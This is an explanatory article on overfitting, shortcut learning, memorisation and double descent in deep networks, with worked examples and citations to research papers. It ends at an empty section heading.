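# Overfitting in deep networks, and why the features they learn differ from the ones people use

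## Training error, test error and three ways a learned rule can go wrong

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. A deep network has many such layers. To train a network to label photographs, people collect photographs with known labels, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gets most of those labels right. Training therefore produces the rule that turns a photograph's pixels into the word "cow", without anyone writing it down.

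Many different rules would classify the training photographs correctly, and some of those rules depend on accidents of the particular photographs. Overfitting means fitting such accidents in a way that raises error on new examples from the same source. People also use the word loosely for any network that does well in training and poorly later, which groups together failures with different causes. A network can rely on a real cue that holds only where the data came from. It can also rely on a pattern that keeps working but that people would not have chosen, or cannot even see.

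### Features, errors and the gap

A feature is a quantity computed from the input that a model can use for its answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues define it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) as any function from inputs to real numbers, which covers both the brightness of one pixel and how furry an animal looks. Engineers used to choose features by hand, such as edge detectors, and fit a simple model to them. In a deep network, every layer's output is a list of features, and training adjusts the weights that produce them. Hardt and Recht describe letting the data determine which features the model uses as the insight behind deep learning in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

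Let $h$ be a rule that maps an input $x$ to an answer, and let the loss $\ell(h(x), y)$ measure how bad that answer is when the correct one is $y$. For classification the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For predicting a number, a common choice is the squared difference. The training error of $h$ is its average loss on the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

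With the 0-or-1 loss this is just the share of training examples that the rule gets wrong. What people actually want to be low is the true risk, the expected loss on a new example $(X, Y)$ from the source of the data:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h(X), Y)]$$

The generalisation gap is the true risk minus the training error, $R(h) - \hat{R}(h)$, so the true risk equals the training error plus the gap. Hardt and Recht call this identity tautological but important, because once the training error is close to zero, the gap is the only remaining concern.

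Nobody can compute the true risk, since nobody knows the full distribution of cow photographs. Practitioners estimate it by keeping some examples out of training and measuring the average loss on those. This average is the test error, and the gap that people report is test error minus training error. The estimate is good because the test examples were not used to choose the rule. For a fixed rule with the 0-or-1 loss and $n$ test examples, the chance that the true risk exceeds the test error by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ is at most $\delta$. With 10,000 test images and $\delta = 0.05$, that margin is 1.2 percentage points. This bound does not apply to training error, because the rule was chosen to do well on the training examples.

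All of this assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. Practitioners make it true of their test sets by splitting the data at random, but this doesn't ensure that it holds for the examples a network receives in use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, quote a description of the assumption as "the big lie in machine learning".

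Training searches a class of rules for one that minimises training error, and deep learning does the search by gradient descent. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the error rises as that weight increases. Each step moves all the weights $w$ a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha \nabla \hat{R}(w_k)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, or learning rate. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, proves that a small enough step against a nonzero gradient lowers the error. For the one-weight rule $h(x) = wx$, with squared loss and a single example where $x = 2$ and $y = 4$, the error at $w = 1$ is 4 and the slope is −8. A step size of 0.05 moves $w$ to 1.4, where the error is 1.44, and the next step moves $w$ to 1.64, where the error is 0.52. Classifiers train on a smooth loss instead of the share of wrong answers, because a tiny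 change to a weight usually leaves that share unchanged. With large datasets, each step uses a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent). The basic procedure gets information about the task only from the examples.

### The classical account

A finite training set doesn't determine what a rule should output for most inputs. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) note in *Mathematics of Data Science* that 100 evenly spaced points cover the interval from 0 to 1 at a spacing of 0.01, but a grid that fine in a five-dimensional cube needs 10 billion points. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. Any number of rules can fit the training images perfectly and disagree on other images, so a learning method needs an inductive bias, something that leads it to select one of these rules over another.

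Classical learning theory gets this bias by limiting the class of rules available in training. The limit is needed because, with enough rules to choose from, one may fit the training data by luck. If ten examples are labelled by coin flips, a rule that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels. With 1,024 such rules guessing independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one has zero training error, even though its true risk is still 50%.

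The more rules there are to try, the more examples it takes to rule out such flukes. For a finite class $H$ and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every rule in the class has a generalisation gap of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 3 percentage points, so training error is a good guide to true risk whichever rule training selects. Hardt and Recht discuss a network with 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 training images. If each weight is a 32-bit number, the bound is about 27. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is true but gives no information about the network's true risk.

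Most classes of interest are infinite, so theorists replace counting with capacity, which is how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary labels. For two-way classification, the standard measure is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points that are not in a row, however the points are labelled. They cannot do this for any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Capacity often grows with the number of weights, but it is not the same thing. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one adjustable number and infinite VC dimension.

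The central theorem of the classical theory is that a class of rules has finite capacity if and only if, given enough examples, training error is probably close to true risk for all its rules at once, whatever the source of the data. This guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower.

But a small class may contain no good rule. The approximation error is the true risk of the best rule in the class, and the estimation error is the extra risk of the rule that training returns. Enlarging the class tends to lower the approximation error and raise the estimation error, which is called the bias-complexity trade-off. A class that is too small leads to underfitting, where the rule misses real patterns, and one that is too large leads to overfitting. Textbooks plot true risk against capacity as a U-shaped curve.

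Three points are enough to show the right-hand side of the U. Suppose the true rule is $y = x$, $x$ is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and every measurement of $y$ is noisy. The training sample is (1, 1.5), (2, 1.5) and (3, 3.3). The straight line with the lowest squared error is $0.9x + 0.3$, which misses all three points and has a training error of 0.18. The quadratic $0.9x^2 - 2.7x + 3.3$ has one more adjustable number and passes through all three points, so its training error is zero.

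| $x$ | Truth | Measured | Line | Quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4 | (not in sample) | 3.9 | 6.9 |

At $x = 4$ the quadratic predicts 6.9. Its mean squared distance from the truth over the four positions is 2.25, compared with 0.015 for the line. The quadratic curves because it fits the noise in the three measurements, which was +0.5, −0.5 and +0.3. Most of its error is at $x = 4$, where no measurement constrains the curve, but it is also further from the truth than the line at each of the three training positions. New measurements from the same source would immediately reveal the quadratic's error.

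The example shows that a more flexible class can overfit, but neither the example nor the theory shows that it must. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the theorem offers a guarantee for simple classes and leaves open how a complex one will do on a particular source. Deep networks often fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a huge class is harmless when training favors the simpler rules inside it, as when a high-order polynomial is fitted with a penalty that grows for higher powers. Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning*, observe that people often use "overfitting" for both the suspiciously close fit and the poor prediction they expect to follow, and they reserve the word for the close fit. It is clearer to call an exact fit interpolation, and to use "overfitting" only when the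 fitted noise makes predictions worse.

### A failure that an ordinary test misses

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures, and most of the camels stand in deserts. The network learns to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it misclassifies easy pictures of cows on a beach.

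Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cow and camel photos. Of the cow photos, 95% show grass and the rest sand, while 95% of the camel photos show sand and the rest grass. The rule "green means cow, anything else means camel" is right on 95% of the training photos and 95% of new photos from the same source, so the generalisation gap is zero. If the proportions are reversed, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the same rule is right only 5% of the time, far worse than guessing at random.

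Grass really does indicate cows in that source, so the problem isn't noise, and a million more photos from it would only confirm the 95%. Ilyas and colleagues measure a feature's usefulness as the average of label times feature, with both coded here as +1 or −1. Greenness scores 0.9 in the original source and −0.9 after the reversal. Minimising training error would favour the grass rule over a rule based on the animal's shape that got 93% of the training photos right.

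Shape is a core feature of this task because it defines the task and stays valid when the data source changes. Background is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but fails under distribution shift, when the data encountered in use come from a different source. Ordinary overfitting can be recognized by a low training error and a high test error. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) points out that there is no such straightforward indicator under distribution shift.

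Geirhos and colleagues produced the same failure in a real network by training a small three-layer network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem, using either shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when location no longer matched the category, which showed that it had learned location. Test scores on pictures with the old layout could not have distinguished the three rules.

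If the source of each example is recorded, the data can still provide some evidence of which cues are unstable. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photos from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference shows that the background is an unstable cue. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the usual practice of pooling and shuffling the data destroys this information.

The distinction between core and shortcut features is less clear than the cow example suggests. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Location was a shortcut in the toy problem only because people meant the task to be about shape. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

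### Different from people without being wrong

A network can therefore learn a different rule from the one people had in mind and still be right. Ilyas and colleagues argue that, to a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other equally predictive feature. They found patterns in standard image datasets that people cannot see but that are enough on their own for good accuracy on the ordinary test set. Patterns that appeared only by chance in the training sample could not produce that accuracy, so they reject "finite-sample overfitting" as the explanation.

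Such patterns keep working on shifted data wherever they persist. Many are non-robust features, which a tiny deliberate change to the image can reverse, and Geirhos and colleagues count the resulting errors as at least partly a kind of shortcut learning. A pattern that still works after a change of camera can therefore cause errors when an attacker alters the image. A difference from human judgments is not itself a defect. In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues observe that the aim in medicine may be to improve on human performance. A network confined to the cues doctors already use would have less room to do so.

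Of the three cases, only fitting noise is overfitting in the strict sense. It is also the only one that normally shows up as a gap between training error and test error on data from the same source.

| What the rule uses | Training data | Same-source test data | Shifted data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted noise | Low error | Higher error | Usually high error |
| Shortcut features | Low error | Low error | High error once the cue breaks |
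| Predictive patterns people do not use | Low error | Low error | Low error if the pattern persists, high if something reverses it |

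## How networks memorise individual examples

A network memorises when it stores the answers to particular training examples instead of a rule that yields them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether networks can do this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by giving them labels that follow no rule. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and automobiles, and replaced every label with a random class. They then trained standard image networks on these labels, using the same settings as for the true ones.

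| Network | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| AlexNet | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. They did no better than guessing on test images, which gives 90% error with ten classes. Training took only a little longer than on the true labels. The networks could still fit the data when random pixels replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

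Inception's ability to fit random labels is a problem for using capacity to explain why deep networks generalise. The classical guarantee covers the whole class of functions a network can represent and has to hold for any source of data, including photographs with random labels, where Inception's generalisation gap is 90 percentage points. The guarantee must allow for a gap that large, so it can't explain why the gap is only 14 points on the true labels. Zhang and colleagues also tried weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is meant to keep a network simple. It lowered Inception's test error on the true labels by only 0.3 points, and the network still fitted the random labels.

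A network trained on random labels still learns something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on 25,000 different ones. It learned the new set faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. They had scaled the weights back to their original size before the second round of training, so larger weights did not cause the speedup.

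One possible explanation is that small patches of a photograph vary much more in some directions than in others, and the first layer's weights come to vary along the same directions. A symmetry argument proves this alignment for Gaussian inputs. Neither the random labels nor the random starting weights favour any direction, so only the variation in the data can make one direction differ from another. Training on random labels first can speed up later training, but with different starting weights and a different number of random classes it slowed later training, because the network's later layers had specialised to the first set of labels. Final test accuracy on real labels was lower whether the earlier training had sped the network up or slowed it down.

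### Shared patterns first, exceptions later

Most real datasets contain some wrong labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in a training set and tracked accuracy on held-out images with correct labels. Held-out accuracy peaked while the network was still getting many training examples wrong, then fell as the network fitted the rest. They also trained a network 100 times from different starting weights, for one pass through the data each time. With real data, the network tended to classify the same examples correctly in every run, whereas with random inputs all examples were about equally hard.

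Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, derives this order from the way gradient descent adds up examples. The gradient for the whole training set is the sum of the gradients for the single examples. Suppose there are two equally good ways to fit example $a$, one of which also helps with example $b$, and likewise for $b$. Write $g_{ab}$ for the shared component and $g_{a}'$ and $g_{b}'$ for the components that help only one example. The sum is

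$$g = g_{a}' + 2g_{ab} + g_{b}'$$

so the weights move twice as far in the shared direction as in either of the others.

The imbalance grows with more examples. In a simple example, 99 of 100 cow photographs are labelled "cow" and one is labelled "camel" by mistake. Each photograph's gradient has a component of length 1 in a direction they all share and another of length 1 in a direction of its own. The mislabelled photograph's shared component points the opposite way, so the gradients sum to 98 in the shared direction and 1 in each of the others. Early training therefore makes the network classify all 100 photographs as cows, including the mislabelled one. As the network gets the other 99 right, their gradients shrink towards zero, but the mislabelled photograph's gradient does not. The component in that photograph's own direction then dominates the total, and further training stores the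 wrong label.

The same argument can be used to predict the speed of learning. A small step lowers the loss by roughly the step size times the squared length of the summed gradient. If $m$ examples have gradients of length 1, this squared length is $m^2$ when they all point the same way but only $m$ when they are all perpendicular, so the loss should fall faster when the gradients align. Chatterjee tested this prediction on 60,000 handwritten digits, shuffling the labels of a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of them. The network eventually fitted every version perfectly, but it took longer when more labels were shuffled and learned the intact labels faster than the shuffled ones. When a quarter or half of the labels were shuffled, the intact examples accounted for most of the early fall in loss and the shuffled ones for most of the later fall. The evidence was weaker at three quarters,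 where the shuffled examples dominated simply because there were more of them.

This is why early stopping works. Practitioners measure error on held-out examples during training and stop when it no longer falls. In the cow example, stopping early leaves the network with the right answer for the mislabelled photograph. Removing one photograph from the training set would barely change the shared component, but it would delete that photograph's own direction. Early learning therefore depends less than later learning on which examples are in the training set.

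*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a version of this for large networks, under assumptions about the data. The first training steps fit only the correct labels. Fitting the wrong ones takes many more steps and moves the weights much further from their starting values. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes the same two stages in a linear classifier, so they don't require depth. Other methods also limit learning along the weakly supported directions. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels while only slightly reducing performance on real data. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes training methods that suppress directions few examples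 share, and that greatly reduce the generalisation gap even with heavy label noise.

Early stopping does not stop a network from learning shortcut features. If 95% of cow photographs show grass, the gradients for "green means cow" add up across examples, as they do for features of the cow itself. Early stopping also doesn't necessarily help on clean data, as Zhang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 with the true labels. Some of the examples a network fits last are mislabelled, but others are unusual photographs with correct labels.

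### When low test error requires memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner sometimes has to memorise such examples to get close to the lowest possible test error. He defines how far a learning method memorises example $i$ as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training with } i] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training without } i]$$

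where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. For a randomly labelled CIFAR-10 image this is about 100% minus 10%, or 90 points. Averaged over examples and training sets, it equals the expected generalisation gap.

A class like "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, for example different species seen from different angles, in foliage or against the sky. A few are common and many are rare. Feldman assumes that for some subpopulations, a learner can't do well until it has seen at least one example of that subpopulation. In a sample of $n$ photographs, many subpopulations will appear exactly once.

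If a training set of $n$ photographs contains only one example of its kind, that example may come from a subpopulation that makes up about $1/n$ of all photographs. Memorising its label then lowers test error by about $1/n$, because similar photographs will turn up again. The example may also be an outlier of a kind that will almost never recur, in which case memorising it gains nothing. Since one example is not enough to tell which case it is, the learner does best to memorise both kinds, because ignoring them all would give up the useful ones.

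Feldman's theorem puts a price on each example left unfitted. In the simplest case,

$$\text{expected error} \geq \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of unfitted single examples}$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that exactly one example of it appeared in the sample. If half the single examples came from subpopulations with frequency $1/n$ and the rest from negligible ones, $\tau_1$ would be $0.5/n$. Feldman calculates that $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$ for $n = 50{,}000$ examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, meaning the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Around 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points higher. With ten balanced classes, the lowest possible error in this setting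 is about 15%.

When a subpopulation has only one training example, the learner should memorise that example's label if it is more likely to be correct than any other, even though this sometimes means memorising an error. If a mislabelled example comes from a common subpopulation, the other examples reveal the correct label, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

How much of this applies to real data depends on how many examples are one of a kind. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later information-theoretic proof that learners must memorise single examples, and points out that the proof assumes extreme data in which single examples play a central role.

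Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those trained with a given example to those trained without it. This avoided the millions of runs needed to retrain the network many times without each example. On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

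"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" found 1,015 pairs of images in CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, in which training on a memorised image raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, reduced accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. This accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%.

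Some of this is an artefact of how people collected the data. The strongest influences, above 0.4, almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which are easy to recognise. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of these pairs were different photographs that looked alike. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class, had only 35 such pairs, as the theory predicts.

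Limiting memorisation therefore reduces accuracy, mostly on rare groups. Some privacy methods formally restrict how much any one example can affect the trained network. Feldman cites a case in which such a method reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising may also help by letting a network combine rare features it has stored separately.

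### How much a language model stores

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It can memorise whole passages as well as labels, but reproducing a passage doesn't prove memorisation. For example, a model may correctly complete a sum from its training data because it can add. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates memorisation from generalisation by measuring how far a model compresses a text.

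A model that gives a text $x$ probability $p(x)$ can encode it in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so better prediction means a shorter code. They compare the trained model $\hat\theta$ with a reference model $\theta$ that stands for general knowledge of the language:

$$\text{mem}(x) = -\log_2 p_{\theta}(x) + \log_2 \max\{p_{\hat\theta}(x),\, p_{\theta}(x)\}$$

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. An arithmetic sum that both models predict well adds almost nothing to the total. On ordinary text, the result depends on the reference model. The experiments used one trained on much more of the same kind of text.

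One study measured the most a model can store by training small models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to generalise. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, giving it exactly 704 bits of information. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). A model with 6.9 million parameters could hold the equivalent of about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

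The 3.6 figure does not apply to all networks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from models trained on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and a different family of models, and got 0.78. In all these studies, storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

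Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens, so it can't have memorised more than a small part of its training text. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity, and then relied increasingly on patterns that many passages share. Around this point, test error follows an unusual pattern known as double descent.

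The same shift appears when researchers try to recover training text. Morris and colleagues gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the rest exactly. With very small training sets, it always did. With large ones, the success rate fell until it matched the rate for passages the model had never seen, so the remaining successes reflected generalisation. Telling whether a passage was in the training set is easier. In some cases a simple test based on the model's loss scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, even though the model reproduced no passages. Morris and colleagues predict that this test will also do no better than guessing for the average passage once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as current models have.

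These results are for the average passage in carefully deduplicated data. They are a poor guide to a passage that appears hundreds of times, because repetition makes memorisation possible. The first time a network is trained on an example, it has no stored information about that example to draw on. Zhang and colleagues saw networks begin to fit random labels only after several passes through the training set. Morris and colleagues found that even after about 250 passes over 8 million random sequences, a model had stored only about 55% of the amount it reached when trained on smaller datasets, and they expected more passes to raise this. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that storing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes.

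When a developer repeatedly trains a large model on a small amount of text, the model's learning in later passes is likely to consist increasingly of memorising particular passages. Training error keeps falling, but memorising these passages does little to help the model predict new text unless that text resembles them.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

A model often needs to learn a rule and memorise exceptions to it. English speakers turn "jump" into "jumped" by a rule, but they have to remember that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study this in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, using a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ its label, +1 or −1, follows a fixed linear rule, and with probability $\varepsilon$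 the label is a coin flip, which they call a fact. The learner isn't told which examples are facts. They test it on new inputs, where it should apply the rule, and on the facts from training, where it should return the label it was trained on.

The learner can't distinguish the facts from label noise. The only difference is that people want the network to memorise the facts. A linear classifier can't both learn the rule perfectly and memorise the facts, because following the rule perfectly would make it get half the facts wrong.

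Farné and colleagues show how extra capacity helps, using kernel methods, which predict a label from the similarity between a new input and each training input. Let $\rho$ be 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For their purposes, a wide range of similarity measures behave like

$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

With $d = 10{,}000$, $\rho$ for two unrelated inputs typically has a magnitude of about 0.01, so $\rho^2$ is about 0.0001. When a training input is compared with itself, both are 1. The squared term therefore affects the prediction at the training input and almost nowhere else, which makes it suited to storing a fact. The linear term also affects predictions at other inputs, and the rule is learned through it.

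For squared loss, the best ratio $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$ is $\pi/(2(1-\varepsilon)^2) - 1$, or about 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts. A learner with this ratio recalls every fact and still applies the rule as well as any method in this family can with squared loss. With twice as many rule examples as input dimensions, its error on new inputs is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for an ideal learner that doesn't have to recall the facts. At a lower ratio, learning the rule as well as possible requires a penalty on large weights, and the learner fails to recall some facts. At a higher ratio, the learner recalls every fact but applies the rule less accurately.

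Quadrupling the data cuts the ideal learner's error to about a quarter, but only halves the error of the kernel methods with squared loss. No one yet knows whether any network can match the ideal learner's rate and also remember the facts.

Farné and colleagues also tried the task on CIFAR-10 photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were 1,228 automobiles with random labels. They froze every layer of a network but the last, and refitted the last with different penalties. When the frozen layers were random, the version with the lowest test error on cats and dogs got many of the automobiles' labels wrong. When the frozen layers came from a trained four-layer network, the version with the lowest test error got every automobile's label right. They don't claim that depth alone made the difference. The test was also easier than the mathematical version in one respect, because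 a network can tell automobiles from cats and dogs, whereas irregular verbs look much like regular ones.

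## When fitting the noise does harm and when it does not

A learner that stores random labels can still predict well if the stored answers barely affect its predictions on new inputs. The three noisy measurements used earlier, (1, 1.5), (2, 1.5) and (3, 3.3), illustrate this. At $x = 4$, the true rule $y = x$ gives 4. The quadratic through all three points predicted 6.9 there, but another exact fit predicts 3.84.

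### One shared weight and three private ones

This second fit has a shared weight $w$, which multiplies $x$, and a private weight $v_i$ for each training example $i$. It predicts $wx_i + v_i$ for training example $i$ and $wx$ for any new input, even one with the same $x$ as a training example.

With four weights and three examples, infinitely many settings fit exactly. If $w = 0$, for instance, the private weights hold the three answers and the rule predicts 0 for every new input. A common choice is the exact fit with the smallest norm, which here means the smallest sum of squared weights. An exact fit must have $v_i = y_i - wx_i$, so this sum is

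$$w^2 + \sum_i (y_i - wx_i)^2$$

Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 minimises the same expression. It has no private weights: it fits $w$ alone, by minimising the squared training errors plus a penalty times $w^2$. The two methods therefore choose the same $w$ on any dataset, although one fits every example exactly and the other doesn't. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + 1} = \frac{14.4}{15} = 0.96$$

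The private weights are what is left over: 0.54, −0.42 and 0.42.

| Rule | Training error | Prediction at $x = 4$ | Mean squared distance from the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 0.18 | 3.9 | 0.015 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 6.9 | 2.25 |
| Shared and private weights | 0 | 3.84 | 0.012 |

The quadratic can fit the noisy points only by bending the whole curve, which changes its predictions for new inputs. The private weights fit the same noise without affecting those predictions.

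The details of a real photograph partly resemble those of other photographs, so they aren't fully private features. If a new input at $x = 4$ had half of the first example's private feature, its prediction would rise by 0.27, to 4.11. More generally, we can replace the private features with $p$ random numbers per input, each with mean 0 and variance $1/p$. When $p$ is large, the random parts of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, and the smallest-norm fit stores the leftovers much as before. On a new input, the stored noise adds an error whose average square is about $0.64/p$, where 0.64 is the sum of the squared leftovers. With 1,000 random numbers this is 0.0006. With 30 it is about 0.02, more than the error caused by $w$ being 0.96 instead of 1.

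### Why the error peaks

Fitting noise does much more harm when there are only about as many features as examples. With one example and one feature, the exact fit is $y/x$, so noise of size $\varepsilon$ puts the weight off by $\varepsilon/x$. If $x$ is 0.01, noise of 0.2 puts it off by 20. With $p$ features, the smallest-norm fit spreads the noise over all of them, and the noise adds $\varepsilon^2/\|x\|^2$ to the squared error in the weights. More features make a small $\|x\|$ less likely. For independent standard normal features, the average of $1/\|x\|^2$ is infinite when $p$ is 1 or 2, and $1/(p-2)$ when $p$ is larger.

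With $n$ examples and about $n$ features, some combination of the training inputs nearly cancels out while the same combination of their noise does not. An exact fit then needs enormous weights. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, give the exact expected squared error on new examples when the features are independent standard normal numbers. Let $a$ be the sum of squared true weights on the $p$ features in use, $b$ the same sum for the features left out, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The error is

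$$(b + \sigma^2)\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right) \quad \text{for } p \leq n-2$$

$$a\left(1 - \frac{n}{p}\right) + (b + \sigma^2)\left(1 + \frac{n}{p-n-1}\right) \quad \text{for } p \geq n+2$$

and infinite in between. Features left out act as extra noise, which is why $b$ appears next to $\sigma^2$. The term $a(1 - n/p)$ is signal that the fit misses, because $n$ examples reveal only $n$ of the $p$ directions.

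The table applies these formulas to 40 examples, with $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ and true weights whose squares sum to 1. In the middle column, ten features carry all the signal and enter the model first. In the last column, 100 features carry equal shares of the signal, as in a plot that Lafon and Thomas reproduce.

| Features used | Error, signal in ten features | Error, signal in 100 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
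| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.26 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 1.56 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 1.69 | 25.4 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 3.04 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the middle column, error falls, peaks where the model can only just fit the data, and falls again, a pattern called double descent. But the second descent never brings the error back to 0.05, and adding useless features eventually raises it. The last column has no first descent, and the largest model has the lowest error. Whether a larger model does better depends on whether the extra features carry signal.

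The formulas also show how more data can increase the error, which is the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With all 100 features in use, going from 80 to 98 examples raises the expected error from 0.41 to 3.98, because the error peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of features. With 200 examples, the error is 0.08.

Physicists described such curves around 1989, and Belkin and colleagues named them "double descent" in 2019. Nakkiran and colleagues then found the pattern in deep networks. In one experiment, they trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels made wrong, for up to 4,000 passes through the data. They located the peak using the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. This number depends on training time as well as network size, so a peak can also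 appear during training. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), they found that the peak was most prominent with added label noise and weaker with early stopping, and that a medium-sized network sometimes did better with less data.

The peak is less of a problem in practice than it might seem. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in studies of how error changes with the size of language models or vision transformers, possibly because of ordinary practices such as early stopping. The number of weights may also be the wrong measure of capacity to plot error against. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that when Curth and colleagues used an effective number of parameters instead, several of these curves turned back into a U, though that work did not cover deep networks.

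### Which exact fit does training find?

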